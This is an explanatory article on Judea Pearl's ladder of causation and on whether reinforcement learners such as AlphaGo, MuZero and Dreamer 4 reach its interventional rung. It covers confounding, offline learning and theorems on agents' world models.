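# Judea Pearl on reinforcement learning and the ladder of causation

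## The three rungs and where Pearl has placed reinforcement learning

The ladder of causation ranks questions about cause and effect on three rungs. The bottom rung holds questions about what one observes, the middle rung questions about what will happen if one acts, and the top rung questions about what would have happened had something been different. Judea Pearl, who devised the ladder, argues that information from a lower rung cannot by itself answer a question from a higher one. Since 2018 he has used the ladder to describe what learning machines can and cannot do. This raises the question of where reinforcement learning belongs, since a reinforcement learning system learns by trying things out.

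Pearl is a professor emeritus of computer science at the University of California, Los Angeles. He developed Bayesian networks, a way for machines to reason with probabilities, and later a mathematical framework for causal inference. He won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, in 2011. In 2026 the Boston Global Forum named him one of 50 "AI Pioneers", as Amstat News reported in *Pearl Named AI Pioneer* (2026).

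### The three rungs

Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, a mathematician turned science writer, presented the ladder to general readers in *The Book of Why* (2018). They name the rungs association, intervention and counterfactuals, or more simply seeing, doing and imagining. They take from Alan Turing the idea of classifying a thinker by the questions it can answer, so they do not have to define causality itself. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) credit Pearl with discovering the ladder and name it after him in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*.

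Pearl's example of aspirin and headaches can illustrate all three rungs. Let X stand for whether a person takes an aspirin and Y for whether the headache is gone two hours later. Suppose, with made-up figures, that half of all headaches are bad and half mild, and that people take aspirin for 80 per cent of the bad ones but only 20 per cent of the mild ones. A bad headache clears up 20 per cent of the time without aspirin and 50 per cent with it. For a mild headache, the figures are 80 and 90 per cent.

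Rung one, association, covers questions of the form P(y|x), the probability of y given that one observes x. Anyone with enough records of past headaches can answer such questions by counting. Of the headaches that people treated with aspirin, 58 per cent cleared up, compared with 68 per cent of the others. Aspirin helps with both bad and mild headaches, but it looks harmful in these figures because people mostly take it for bad ones, which tend to last longer anyway. Severity is a confounder, a common cause of the action and the outcome.

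Rung two, intervention, covers P(y|do(x)): how probable is y if one sets X to x? The "do" means that X takes its value from whoever intervenes, and no longer from whatever normally determines it, in this case how much the head hurts. If everybody took aspirin, 70 per cent of headaches would clear up; if nobody did, 50 per cent would. Writing s for severity, the two formulas differ in one term:

P(y|x) = Σₛ P(y|x, s) P(s|x)

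P(y|do(x)) = Σₛ P(y|x, s) P(s)

Observation weights the recovery rates by how common bad headaches are among the people who chose x, while intervention weights them by how common bad headaches are among everyone. A randomised trial would give the 70 and 50 per cent directly. The old file would too, if it includes severity and the analyst knows to adjust for it. That knowledge is causal and has to come from outside the file. Pearl and Mackenzie claim that without an experiment or a causal model, no quantity of records will get anyone from rung one to rung two.

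Rung three, counterfactuals, covers P(y_x|x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′. Suppose a woman took an aspirin and her headache went away. Would she still have it if she had not taken the pill? Nobody can rerun her afternoon without the aspirin. If aspirin never makes a headache last longer, the made-up figures put the probability that she would still be in pain at 45 per cent. If aspirin instead clears some headaches and prolongs others, so that among headaches of equal severity the outcome with the pill does not help predict the outcome without it, the probability is 61 per cent. A randomised trial on other people would not settle the matter, because it would return the same 70 and 50 per cent in both cases.

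Readers often conflate rungs two and three. In *On Tim Maudlin's Review of The Book of Why*, a September 2019 post on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, Pearl counted the difference between them among the "not-so-obvious points in the book".

### Structural causal models and reinforcement learning

A structural causal model is a set of equations stating how each variable is produced by its causes and by unobserved background factors. The headache example has three equations, S = U₁, X = f(S, U₂) and Y = g(X, S, U₃). Severity (S) depends only on background factors, taking aspirin (X) depends on severity and on things like whether there is any in the house, and recovery (Y) depends on the pill, the severity and the person's constitution. The functions are deterministic, so all the uncertainty comes from the U's. In a 2024 interview, the Causal Bandits Podcast's *Free Will, LLMs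 & Intelligence*, Pearl recalled that he arrived at this formulation around 1991 and that it felt like "a trauma" after two decades of purely probabilistic work. We can use one such model to answer questions on every rung. For an association, we compute how X and Y vary together under the original equations. For an intervention, we replace the equation for X with X = x and leave the others unchanged. For a counterfactual, we first use what actually happened to narrow down the background factors of that particular case, then replace the equation for X and compute Y again.

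Reinforcement learning is training in which an agent acts, receives rewards and adjusts its policy to earn more reward. The policy, often written π(a|s), is the agent's rule for choosing an action a in each situation s. After each action the environment returns a reward and a new situation. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, where later rewards usually count for somewhat less. For example, an app that sometimes suggests aspirin and sometimes suggests waiting could learn this way if it scored a point whenever the user's headache had gone. The app learns online if it learns from its own suggestions as it makes them, and offline if it learns from a fixed record, such as data on what people did before the app existed. The distinction matters for the ladder because an offline learner may learn from the same misleading figures of 58 and 68 per cent that anyone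 else would see.

AlphaGo is a program by Google's subsidiary DeepMind that plays the board game Go. It learned partly from human games and partly by playing against itself, and it beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016.

Many people readily place reinforcement learning systems on rung two rather than rung one. The usual reason, given in the Packt textbook section *Is all machine learning causally the same?*, is that an agent that interacts with its environment can intervene in it, which intuitively puts it on rung two.

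### Pearl's placements from 2018 to 2026

The Book of Why puts AlphaGo on the first rung, though a common summary says Pearl puts it on the second. In chapter 1, Pearl and Mackenzie assign the learning machines of the time to rung one, together with most animals. They compare an owl predicting where a rat will be with a Go program that searches millions of recorded games for moves that tend to accompany wins. On their account, both only detect regularities. They then cite AlphaGo as a program whose designers know that it works but not why, and they expect this opacity of any system on the first rung.

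Their description fits only part of what AlphaGo did. A program that studies other people's games is in the position of the analyst with the headache file, but one that plays a move and sees the result is not, and the book's own criteria allow for this difference. Pearl and Mackenzie put tool users on rung two if they plan rather than merely imitate, and they suppose that babies learn much of what they know about causes by experiment. They do not discuss self-play there. Their verdict on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, is also conditional. They say such systems cannot answer questions about interventions as long as they have only observational data and no causal model.

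The second condition matters for Go. In chapter 10, *Big Data, Artificial Intelligence, and the Big Questions*, Pearl and Mackenzie again treat deep learning as confined to rung one, with AlphaGo as the typical example, but they say this limit does AlphaGo no harm. They argue that the board and the rules already amount to an adequate causal model of the world of Go. For any position and any legal move, including moves that nobody has ever played, the rules fix the position that results. No hidden factor such as severity influences both the choice of move and its immediate result. The limit does harm, they say, in fields such as medicine, economics and education, where many causes interact and a system has data only on their surface effects.

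If the rules are a causal model and the program has the rules, then AlphaGo as a whole has a causal model, and the first-rung classification applies only to its neural networks, or to what they could learn from game records alone. Pearl and Mackenzie do not make this distinction themselves, but it is the most natural way to reconcile the two chapters.

Pearl was blunter in interviews at the time. In May 2018 he said in Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* that deep-learning systems were "all stuck there on the level of associations". He called their achievements curve fitting, though he was impressed by how many problems curve fitting had solved. He gave the example of labelling pictures as "cat" or "tiger", and described all current machine learning as diagnostic in this way. That was a poor description of reinforcement learning even then,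 since an agent that chooses moves has to take their effects into account. Pearl proposed giving machines a model of the environment, which people would program at first and machines would later put forward and test for themselves.

By 2019 Pearl's published position allowed for learning by action. He wrote that year that a child learns the effects of interventions by playing with the things around it, and that AI planners gain interventional knowledge by carrying out the actions open to them. In his terms, this is second-rung knowledge. He reserved his criticism for systems that rely on associations alone, which he said cannot reason about novel actions. He also mentioned causal methods as a way for reinforcement learning to evaluate policies with actions outside its training.

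He made the same argument in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Judea Pearl* (2019). He imagined a robot that watches 200 executions by firing squad and records only whether the court gave an order, whether the soldiers shot and whether the prisoner died. Because these always occur together, the robot cannot work out what would happen if one soldier held his fire. Fridman asked whether machine learning by definition only looks at facts. "Right now they only look at the facts," Pearl answered, and he agreed that the way to change this was "playful manipulation", by which he meant intervening. A soldier falling ill by chance would also serve as an intervention, because random illness works like a randomised experiment.

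Pearl also discussed chess in that conversation, and his remarks apply to AlphaGo. He pointed out that the rules of chess already determine whether White has a winning first move, but nobody can carry out the derivation. A chess master has stored judgements of complicated positions that other people would have to work out afresh, and Pearl counted storing derivable answers in this way as one of the most important kinds of learning. A program that learns to evaluate Go positions does something similar. The rules already specify what each move does to the board, and the program learns which of the resulting positions are worth reaching.

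In a Twitter thread from about July 2021, Pearl wrote that physical interventions take a learner to rung two but not to rung three.

Pearl made his most direct statement on reinforcement learning in September 2023, when his co-author interviewed him for the American Statistical Association's members' magazine in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023). Asked whether reinforcement learning enables a machine to understand level two by giving it data on interventions, Pearl said, "Yes, that is correct," but added, "I would say it's at level one and three-fourths." A program that has played many games of chess can decide that one move gives it a better chance of checkmate than another, but Pearl placed it short of level two because it can infer nothing about a move it has not tried or about what two actions would do in combination.

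The fraction makes sense as a judgement about the range of questions an agent can answer, which is how Pearl has always graded thinkers. An agent may know P(y|do(x)) for the values of x it has tried and still be unable to answer questions about other interventions, whereas someone with a structural causal model can set any variable in the equations to any value. The fraction has no mathematical meaning, since the hierarchy contains nothing between P(y|x) and P(y|do(x)).

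In the same interview, Mackenzie reminded Pearl that they had placed AI programs on level one in 2018 and asked whether this had changed. Pearl said it had, because language models are trained on text, "and text may contain information on levels two and three". People sometimes confuse this concession with his remark on reinforcement learning. He said he had been forced to reconsider his proof that observational data cannot answer causal questions, because he had overlooked the possibility that training data might already contain the answers in words. He had tried the firing squad problem on ChatGPT, which after some prompting gave what he called an A+ answer, that the prisoner would have died anyway because the other soldier would have shot. He maintained that ChatGPT has no causal model of its own and would need fresh prompting for a problem with the same structure about, say, inoculations.

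So he described two separate ways past the first rung. A language model gets there by adopting what people have written about causes, and a reinforcement learner by acting. His concession about text doesn't apply to a program that learns from the moves and results of a game, nor does his three-quarters mark apply to language models. Readers on the forum LessWrong discussed the interview under the heading *At 87 Pearl is still able to change his mind*. The heading is fair about text, but he had less to take back on reinforcement learning, because the book's first-rung example was a program that studied old games, and by 2019 he had already accepted that machines can learn the effects of interventions by acting.

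Pearl's later interviews add little about reinforcement learning, and he did not mention it on the Causal Bandits Podcast in 2024. When asked how a future general AI would learn causality, he said it would learn as people do, reaching level two through experiment and level three through hypothesis and imagination. He said that even infinite observational data would not lead from level one to level two, and that what matters is how someone obtained the data. That principle favours agents that produce their data by acting, though he did not apply it to such agents. He described language models as working with a "salad of rumors" about other people's causal models.

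Reinforcement learning also did not come up in causaLens' *Judea Pearl on the Future of AI*, a conversation with the head of a company that sells causal AI. In that interview, Pearl grouped deep learning with ordinary statistics and assigned questions about the effects of actions to level one, so his numbering differs from the book's. The blog post *Scaling wont get you to AGI* (2026) relays remarks by Pearl, circulated in February 2026, about the mathematical limits of language models. The placements described above come from the 2018 edition of The Book of Why; UCLA Samueli's profile *Judea Pearl* lists a second edition from 2025. Pearl's September 2023 answer is the latest statement found in which he places reinforcement learning on the ladder.

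His statements raise three questions. Does an agent learn P(y|do(x)) by choosing its own actions, or can its experience mislead it, as the headache file misled the analyst? If it does learn the effects of the actions it has tried, what can it know about those it hasn't tried? And can it answer counterfactual questions from its own trials alone?

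## When learning by trial and error measures the effect of an action

An agent that chooses its own actions seems to be running an experiment. Suppose the aspirin app tosses a coin to decide what to suggest, and its users do as it suggests. Headache severity then doesn't affect who takes the pill, so no hidden common cause links the action with the reward. As trials accumulate, the app's averages will approach the effects of the two actions, as they would in a randomised trial. By this argument, a reinforcement learner is on rung two simply because it acts.

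An early version of the argument came from Colyer (2018), in *The seven tools of causal inference with reflections on machine learning*, a blog post about a paper by Pearl with the same title. Colyer placed reinforcement learning on Pearl's second level, intervention, because such a system has to predict, for example, what will happen if it moves its knight to a certain square. But these systems work in very well-defined environments, the post adds, while the second level also includes open-ended questions, such as what will happen if a shop doubles a price. Colyer would have expected sales data from earlier price rises to answer the pricing question, but relays Pearl's objection that market conditions may have been different then. Whoever raised the price had reasons for it, and if those reasons also affected sales, the old figures combine their effect with the effect of the price.

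### What the learner has to see

Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, work out when acting protects a learner from this kind of mistake. They use the example of a hockey player deciding whether to shoot, which is easier to follow with some invented percentages. Suppose half the players are healthy and half are injured. Healthy players shoot 80 per cent of the time and score on 50 per cent of their shots. Injured players shoot 20 per cent of the time and score on 10 per cent. A coach who studies the match records but cannot see injuries finds that 42 per cent of shots score, because four shots in five come from healthy players:

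P(goal|shot) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42

If the coach made every player shoot, half the shots would come from injured players:

P(goal|do(shot)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30

A gap of this size can reverse a decision. Suppose passing leads to a goal 35 per cent of the time, whatever the player's health. Shooting has the higher success rate in the records, 42 per cent to 35, but a team ordered always to shoot would score less often than one ordered always to pass.

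A player who knows whether they are injured is not misled, because healthy players score on half their shots whether they chose to shoot or the coach told them to, and injured players score on a tenth of theirs either way. A player who learns this will shoot when healthy and pass when injured.

The coach can also get the right answer without finding out who is injured, by tossing a coin to decide who shoots. Injuries then no longer influence the decision, and the coach's own tally will come out near 30 per cent. So a learner has to observe whatever influenced the choice of action, but it doesn't have to observe everything that affects the reward. In Schulte and Poupart's original version, a player shoots only when healthy and close to the goal, and scores only if, in addition, the goalkeeper is unfit. Nobody sees the goalkeeper's condition, but this doesn't bias the estimate because that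 condition has no influence on the decision to shoot. The player's health does influence the decision, and an observer who can't see the player's health would put the chance of scoring at 1/2 when the effect of shooting is 1/4.

Schulte and Poupart call a set of observed variables "action sufficient" if it includes every direct cause of the action. Their lemma is that for such a set of observations o, an action a and any outcome y,

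P(y|o, do(a)) = P(y|o, a)

In a causal model, the probability of a complete course of events is the product of the probabilities of each variable's value given its direct causes. Intervening on the action removes the action's factor from this product and leaves the others unchanged. If the learner holds all the causes of the action fixed, the action's factor is the same in every case the learner averages over, so it cancels out. Among healthy players, the factor for shooting is always 0.8. The coach averages over cases where it is 0.8 and cases where it is 0.2, so it doesn't cancel, and healthy players count four times as much as injured ones. The factor must also be greater than zero, so the lemma does not cover actions the player never takes.

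Most reinforcement learners are designed to maximize long-run reward. Many estimate a Q-value, the expected total reward from taking an action now and following a given policy afterwards. Schulte and Poupart prove that the equality also holds for Q-values, because these are calculated step by step from the probabilities of the next reward and the next observation. This does not require the learner to have a causal model.

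Online learning meets the condition because the policy that acts and the policy that learns receive the same observations. A program's choice depends on its inputs, its memory and perhaps a random number, all of which it can access. This remains true when the program learns from its own old trials, which is called off-policy learning because an earlier version of the policy produced the data.

The learner does have to use the information it acted on. A player who considers their own health before shooting, but records only shots and goals, will get 42 per cent, as the coach did. For the same reason, Schulte and Poupart say the learner must take into account the agent's beliefs, which sum up its past observations. They also assume that an agent knows what its decisions are based on, which is reasonable for a program but doubtful for people. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction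 to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, cite neuroscience research suggesting that subconscious activity can influence a decision several seconds before a person consciously makes it.

### Learning from someone else's record

Offline learning can fail the condition because someone else chose the actions, perhaps for reasons missing from the record. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) notes that recording every relevant factor can be expensive or impossible. Schulte and Poupart give the example of a program that learns to drive from drone footage, which shows where the other cars are but not their tail lights. The drivers in the footage brake when the tail lights of the car in front come on, so braking tends to occur at dangerous moments. The footage doesn't show the program why, and more footage of the same kind would not fix this.

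Learning a world model from such a record first does not help either. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, point out that the resulting model describes what happened under the old policy, not what would happen under a new policy that cannot see the hidden factor.

Some offline records can still be used to measure the effects of actions. Schulte and Poupart give the example of AlphaGo, whose training began with the games of Go masters. Everyone can see the whole board, so in their view the program has access to the causes of the masters' moves, and the condition holds. This fits poorly with The Book of Why, which uses a program that learns from old games as its standard example of a first-rung learner. Schulte and Poupart's argument is sound for a move's effect on the board, which the rules fix, but weaker for its effect on the chance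 of winning. Strong players choose different moves from weak ones and also play better afterwards, so their favourite moves will look better than they are unless the record includes the players' strength.

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested offline learners on twelve Atari video games with a hidden confounder. A trained program, the demonstrator, played each game and saw the full screen. The learners received its moves and rewards, but part of the screen was hidden from them, both in this data and when they later played. In Pong, the hidden part included the opponent's paddle. The demonstrator tended to hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so shots to the centre looked more effective to the learners than they were.

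The researchers trained each learner five times per game, for a million steps each time, and divided its scores by the demonstrator's, so a score of 1 matches the demonstrator. DQN, a standard method that estimates Q-values with a neural network, averaged 0.10 when it learned from the demonstrator. The researchers' variant, Causal-DQN, averaged 1.04 and beat the demonstrator in seven of the twelve games. Causal-DQN updates its estimate for the demonstrator's move in the usual way, but for every other move it assumes the lowest possible reward and the worst next situation. This gives a lower bound on the move's true value that holds whatever the mask hides.

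The gap between 0.10 and 1.04 does not measure the harm from confounding alone. A standard DQN that played the masked games itself averaged only 0.13, although its own actions were not confounded, and it usually began to improve only after about three million steps. The mask evidently made the games hard to learn even without confounding. The main results also include no standard DQN that saw the full screen while learning from the demonstrator, so it is unclear how much of the failure came simply from learning from another player's moves.

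Two other experiments add limited evidence. In *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026) hid the angle of a simulated hopping robot's thigh joint from the learner, but not from the program that produced the offline data. Guidance from a standard offline method designed to be cautious about unfamiliar actions did not make up for the missing angle, which suggests that general caution is not enough. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varied the strength of the confounding in simulated one-step decisions such as setting prices. The standard policy received less reward as confounding grew, while a policy that used measurable stand-ins for the hidden factor kept its reward high.

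### Interventional data and the means to represent an intervention

Gonzalez-Soto and Orihuela Espina (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning is not a Causal problem*, deny that acting puts reinforcement learning on rung two. They distinguish a real situation, which may well involve an agent that manipulates its environment, from the mathematics used to describe it. The usual mathematics, the Markov decision process, contains only ordinary conditional probabilities, such as the probability of the next situation given the present one and the action. They compare association and causation to addition and multiplication, because nobody can solve an equation in one with rules that hold only for the other. Causation has a direction, they argue, whereas a joint probability can be written as either P(x|y)P(y) or P(y|x)P(x). They conclude that reinforcement learning can learn only from correlations, a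 view they also attribute to Pearl. They suggest, as a possible remedy, writing do(a) into the Bellman equations, which define the value of a situation in terms of the values of those that may follow it.

Their analogy establishes that P(y|a) and P(y|do(a)) are different concepts, but the two can still have the same value. Schulte and Poupart's lemma gives the condition under which they do, and for an online learner that meets it, the rewritten Bellman equations would return the same numbers as the old ones. The lack of direction is not much of an obstacle either, because the learner's data arrive in order of time and a reward cannot cause an earlier action. Gonzalez-Soto and Orihuela Espina are still right about the notation, which matters once the learner is given previously collected data.

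The 2026 introduction by Bareinboim and colleagues illustrates the problem with a shop manager who decides each day whether to restock. Hidden operating errors affect both the decision and the profit. When the shelves are empty and the manager does not restock, the records show a profit 10 per cent of the time. If a program takes over and leaves the shelves empty regardless of those errors, the shop makes a profit 82 per cent of the time. Either set of figures can define a valid Markov decision process, and nothing in the formalism shows which set comes from observation and which from intervention. The introduction also proves that environments with identical records can respond differently to interventions, so a learner cannot tell which kind of figures it has by collecting more of them.

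For this reason, the introduction classifies learning by how the agent obtains its data. Learning from another agent's behaviour counts as seeing, on rung one, and online learning counts as doing, on rung two. A learner that only sees can still work out the effects of actions if it is safe to assume there are no unmeasured confounders, or if it has a causal diagram that shows which variables to adjust for. An online learner can evaluate the actions it tries without the assumption or the diagram. In a December 2024 version, Bareinboim and colleagues simply listed reinforcement learning on rung two in their table of the hierarchy, with supervised and unsupervised learning on rung one.

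Most of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish having interventional data from being able to represent an intervention. An online learner has the data, so its averages correctly answer rung-two questions about the actions it takes. But a standard learner cannot represent an intervention, so the same program that arrives at 30 per cent when it calls the plays and 42 per cent when it learns from the match records treats both figures in the same way. It is still an open question how many rung-two questions a learner must be able to answer to reach rung two, and Pearl's "one and three-fourths" depends on the questions about actions it has not tried.

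## Untried actions and agents that use a model

Pearl placed reinforcement learning at "one and three-fourths" on the ladder for two reasons. He argued that a program trained on chess can infer nothing about a move it has not tried, and that it cannot work out the joint effect of two actions from their separate effects. "For that, again, you would need a causal model," he told Mackenzie. His claim about combined actions is a matter of logic and can be proved with a small example, but whether he is right about untried moves depends on the kind of agent.

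### Two actions at once

Suppose that 20 of every 100 patients recover without treatment, 60 recover with drug A alone and 60 with drug B alone. The figures come from large randomised trials, so confounding does not affect them. How many patients will recover if they take both drugs?

If the patients take both drugs, 90 could recover. Each drug helps 40 of the 80 patients who would otherwise stay ill, so if 10 of those patients would respond to either drug alone, the two together help 70. But only 10 could recover if the drugs react in the body to form a poison. Trials of a single drug give the same results in both cases, so no number of such trials could tell them apart.

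An extra assumption would determine how many patients recover when given both drugs. If each drug halves the number of patients who stay ill, whether or not they also take the other, then 80 will recover. If the benefits add up, all 100 will. Choosing between these assumptions requires some knowledge of how the drugs work. A causal diagram is not enough, because it has the same two arrows in every case, one from each drug to recovery. Only the equation for recovery differs, so Pearl's remedy works only if the causal model includes that equation, or enough of the chemistry to derive it.

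The agent could also try both drugs together and treat the combination as a third action. That is easy with two drugs, but ten drugs give 1,024 combinations and thirty give more than a billion. Giving the drugs in sequence helps somewhat. If the agent observes everything relevant about the patient after giving drug A, it can treat giving B as an action in a new situation and chain its predictions for the two steps. But it still has to know what B does to a patient who already has A in the blood, and the single-drug trials don't test that.

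### Moves the agent has not tried

The simplest reinforcement learners keep a table with a separate value for each action in each situation. If such an agent has never tried an action, the table still holds the programmer's initial value for it. Pearl's objection is entirely correct for this kind of agent.

Most modern agents use a neural network instead of a table, so what they learn from one trial also changes their estimates for similar actions and situations. A Go program needs this because nearly every position after the opening is new to it. An app that has tried aspirin doses of 300 and 600 mg will probably give a sensible estimate for 450 mg, even though it has never tried that dose. But the same network will also return an estimate for 30,000 mg, a dangerous overdose, and its trials give no reason to trust that estimate. The network relies on similar actions having similar effects,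 and it cannot tell from its trials where this stops being true. Its skill may also be narrow. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go with the same design, but *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

An agent with a model can correctly predict the effects of an action it has never tried, provided the model is right about that action. AlphaGo had such a model as well as neural networks.

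### What each part of AlphaGo contributes

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, which uses policy networks to suggest moves and value networks to judge how good a position is. AlphaGo first learned to match expert players' moves, using a database of about 30 million moves. On Pearl's account this is rung-one learning, because it captures what strong players tend to do in a given position. AlphaGo then played many games against itself. Because it chose the moves, these games gave it interventional data, but only about the moves it played.

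During a match, AlphaGo also searched ahead. It used the rules to work out the position after a candidate move, then after each plausible reply, and so on. The policy network narrowed the search to promising moves, and the value network made it unnecessary to play every line out to the end.

Neither of Pearl's objections applies to the search. In The Book of Why, Pearl and Mackenzie treat the rules of Go as an adequate causal model of the game. The rules also give the results of moves and sequences that nobody has tried. Pearl's 2023 description of a chess program therefore fits a network that learns only from results, but not a program that also uses the rules to look ahead.

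However, knowing the rules is not enough for the program to judge who is likely to win from an unfamiliar position or which moves deserve attention. Lee Sedol won the fourth game of his match against AlphaGo after an unexpected 78th move. Aja Huang of DeepMind later explained that AlphaGo's networks had not rated the move as likely, and that the program failed to find the right continuation. The rules covered that move as well as any other, but a model helps little with moves that the search neglects.

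A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself, without human games, and beat an early version of AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero then reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours. AlphaGo's rung-one stage was therefore unnecessary. But programmers still gave both systems the rules, so these results don't show whether an agent can learn its model for itself.

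### Agents that learn their own model

MuZero, the next program in the series, learned its own model. According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), it has access to the game only when it makes an actual move, and it searches ahead entirely within its learned model. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues built the model from three functions. The first turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and estimates which actions are promising and how much reward will follow. Training improves these predictions up to five steps ahead, but it doesn't require the hidden states to correspond to real positions on the board.

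MuZero played Go slightly better than AlphaZero, which was given the rules. It also did as well as a program with a perfect model when both searched for up to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than MuZero's searches in training. It beat the best previous model-free agent in 42 of 57 Atari video games.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) came close to testing Pearl's claim in *What model does MuZero learn?*, though that was not their aim. They trained MuZero on three simple tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. They had its model predict the total reward for every possible sequence of four or eight actions. The less likely MuZero was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error. They also ran the search without the policy network, so that it no longer favoured familiar actions. This worked to some extent for the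 pole but failed completely on the other two tasks.

These results suggest that Pearl's objection still partly applies when an agent learns its own model. MuZero can make predictions about actions it has hardly tried, but those are its least reliable predictions. Its success in Go doesn't contradict this, because there the policy network steered the search towards moves that MuZero would normally consider. Jinke He and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other kinds of model. MuZero's model predicts only what matters for reward, and a model that has to predict everything the agent sees might generalise better.

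The term "world model" now covers both kinds, along with video generators and learned simulators, according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026). *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which predicts video. It learned to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools, from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. It first learned to predict the next frames from the previous ones and the player's mouse and keyboard actions, then practised by reinforcement learning inside its own predictions. It did not act in the real game until the researchers tested it.

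In 1,000 test games of an hour each, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe 29 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for a large vision-language model adapted to imitate the players. It found a diamond in 0.7 per cent of games, which no agent had done before without practising in the game itself. When people tried 16 tasks inside the model, such as building a wall or riding a boat, they completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. But the model uses only the last 9.6 seconds of play to make its predictions, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

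Hafner and colleagues also tested whether the model could predict the effects of actions in places where it had seen video but no record of the players' actions. Minecraft has an ordinary world and two others, the Nether and the End, which look quite different. They trained the model on video from all three but included the players' actions only for the ordinary world. They scored its predictions for the Nether and the End on a scale from 0, for a model trained without any actions, to 100, for one trained with all of them. It scored 76 on one measure of image accuracy and 80 on another.

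So the model had learned something general about what the actions do. But these were familiar actions in a new setting, and the model had at least watched video of that setting. Pearl's example involves a new action in a familiar setting, which the experiment did not test.

### What a capable agent must have learned

MuZero and Dreamer 4 have models because their designers built them to learn models. Two theorems from Google DeepMind describe what any sufficiently capable agent must have learned, whatever its design.

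In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) respond directly to Pearl's conjecture that human-level AI requires causal reasoning. They consider an agent that keeps making good decisions when someone intervenes in its environment. The agent learns which intervention has taken place but cannot practise under the new conditions.

A simple case shows how the proof works. Suppose an agent has to say each morning whether a road is icy, without seeing it, and scores a point for being right. We want to know what salt does to the ice, but can observe only the agent's answers. If we tell the agent that someone has salted the road, it answers "clear". If we tell it that someone has covered the road in ice, it answers "icy". Now we tell it that a lottery chose between the two, with probability q of salting. The road is then clear with probability q × P(clear|do(salt)), and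 the best answer changes from "icy" to "clear" when this product passes one half. If the agent changes its answer at q = 0.625, then

P(clear|do(salt)) = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8

We can find the figure for an unsalted road in the same way, and if the two figures differ, salt affects the ice. Richens and Everitt prove that by asking enough questions of this kind, we can recover the causal diagram and the probabilities for every variable that influences the score, including variables the agent never sees. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the resulting model is approximate and may omit weak causal links.

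The proof assumes that we know the scoring rule, that no single policy is best under all conditions, and that the agent copes with interventions on every relevant variable. It also excludes a few environments in which the probabilities cancel out exactly. Finally, the agent's decisions must not affect the environment, just as saying "icy" does not change the road. This restriction matters most here because it excludes ordinary reinforcement learning, where an action such as a move in Go changes the board. Richens and Everitt expect that the theorem can be extended.

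The theorem supports Pearl's view that causal knowledge is necessary, but it does not show how an agent could get it. An agent that chooses well under every intervention already has much rung-two knowledge, and Richens and Everitt note that it cannot acquire that knowledge from data that leave the causal structure undetermined. The model they recover is also less than a structural causal model, because it gives the probabilities that follow from an intervention but not the equations that produce each individual outcome.

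*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose actions do change their environment. The agent in the paper can pursue many goals, each a sequence of up to n steps to complete. For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Suppose we want to know how often pressing a lever opens a door. We tell the agent to press the lever 100 times, returning to it after each attempt, and to bet with its very first action on one of two outcomes: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. When r is small, a good agent bets on "more". As we raise r, it switches to "at most" near the median number of openings, so a switch at about 30 means that the door opens roughly 30 per cent of the time. By repeating this for every situation, action and result, we can reconstruct the environment's transition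 probabilities from the agent's choices alone. If P is the true probability of a result, the error is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

With P = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, that is about 0.07. The error shrinks as the agent becomes able to achieve longer goals. The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate results, because they need to know which action is best but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The average error fell as the agents mastered longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions.

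This theorem bears on Pearl's remarks about reinforcement learning, though it is not a reply to them. The reconstructed model covers every action in every situation, so an agent that knew nothing about some action could not be good at every goal that depends on it. This doesn't refute Pearl, because the theorem assumes an agent that is already competent and leaves open how it could have become competent without trying the action or learning about it in some other way.

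The proof also assumes a finite environment with fixed probabilities, in which the agent sees everything and can reach any state from any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the original theorem in support of training language models to predict how an agent's environment will respond.

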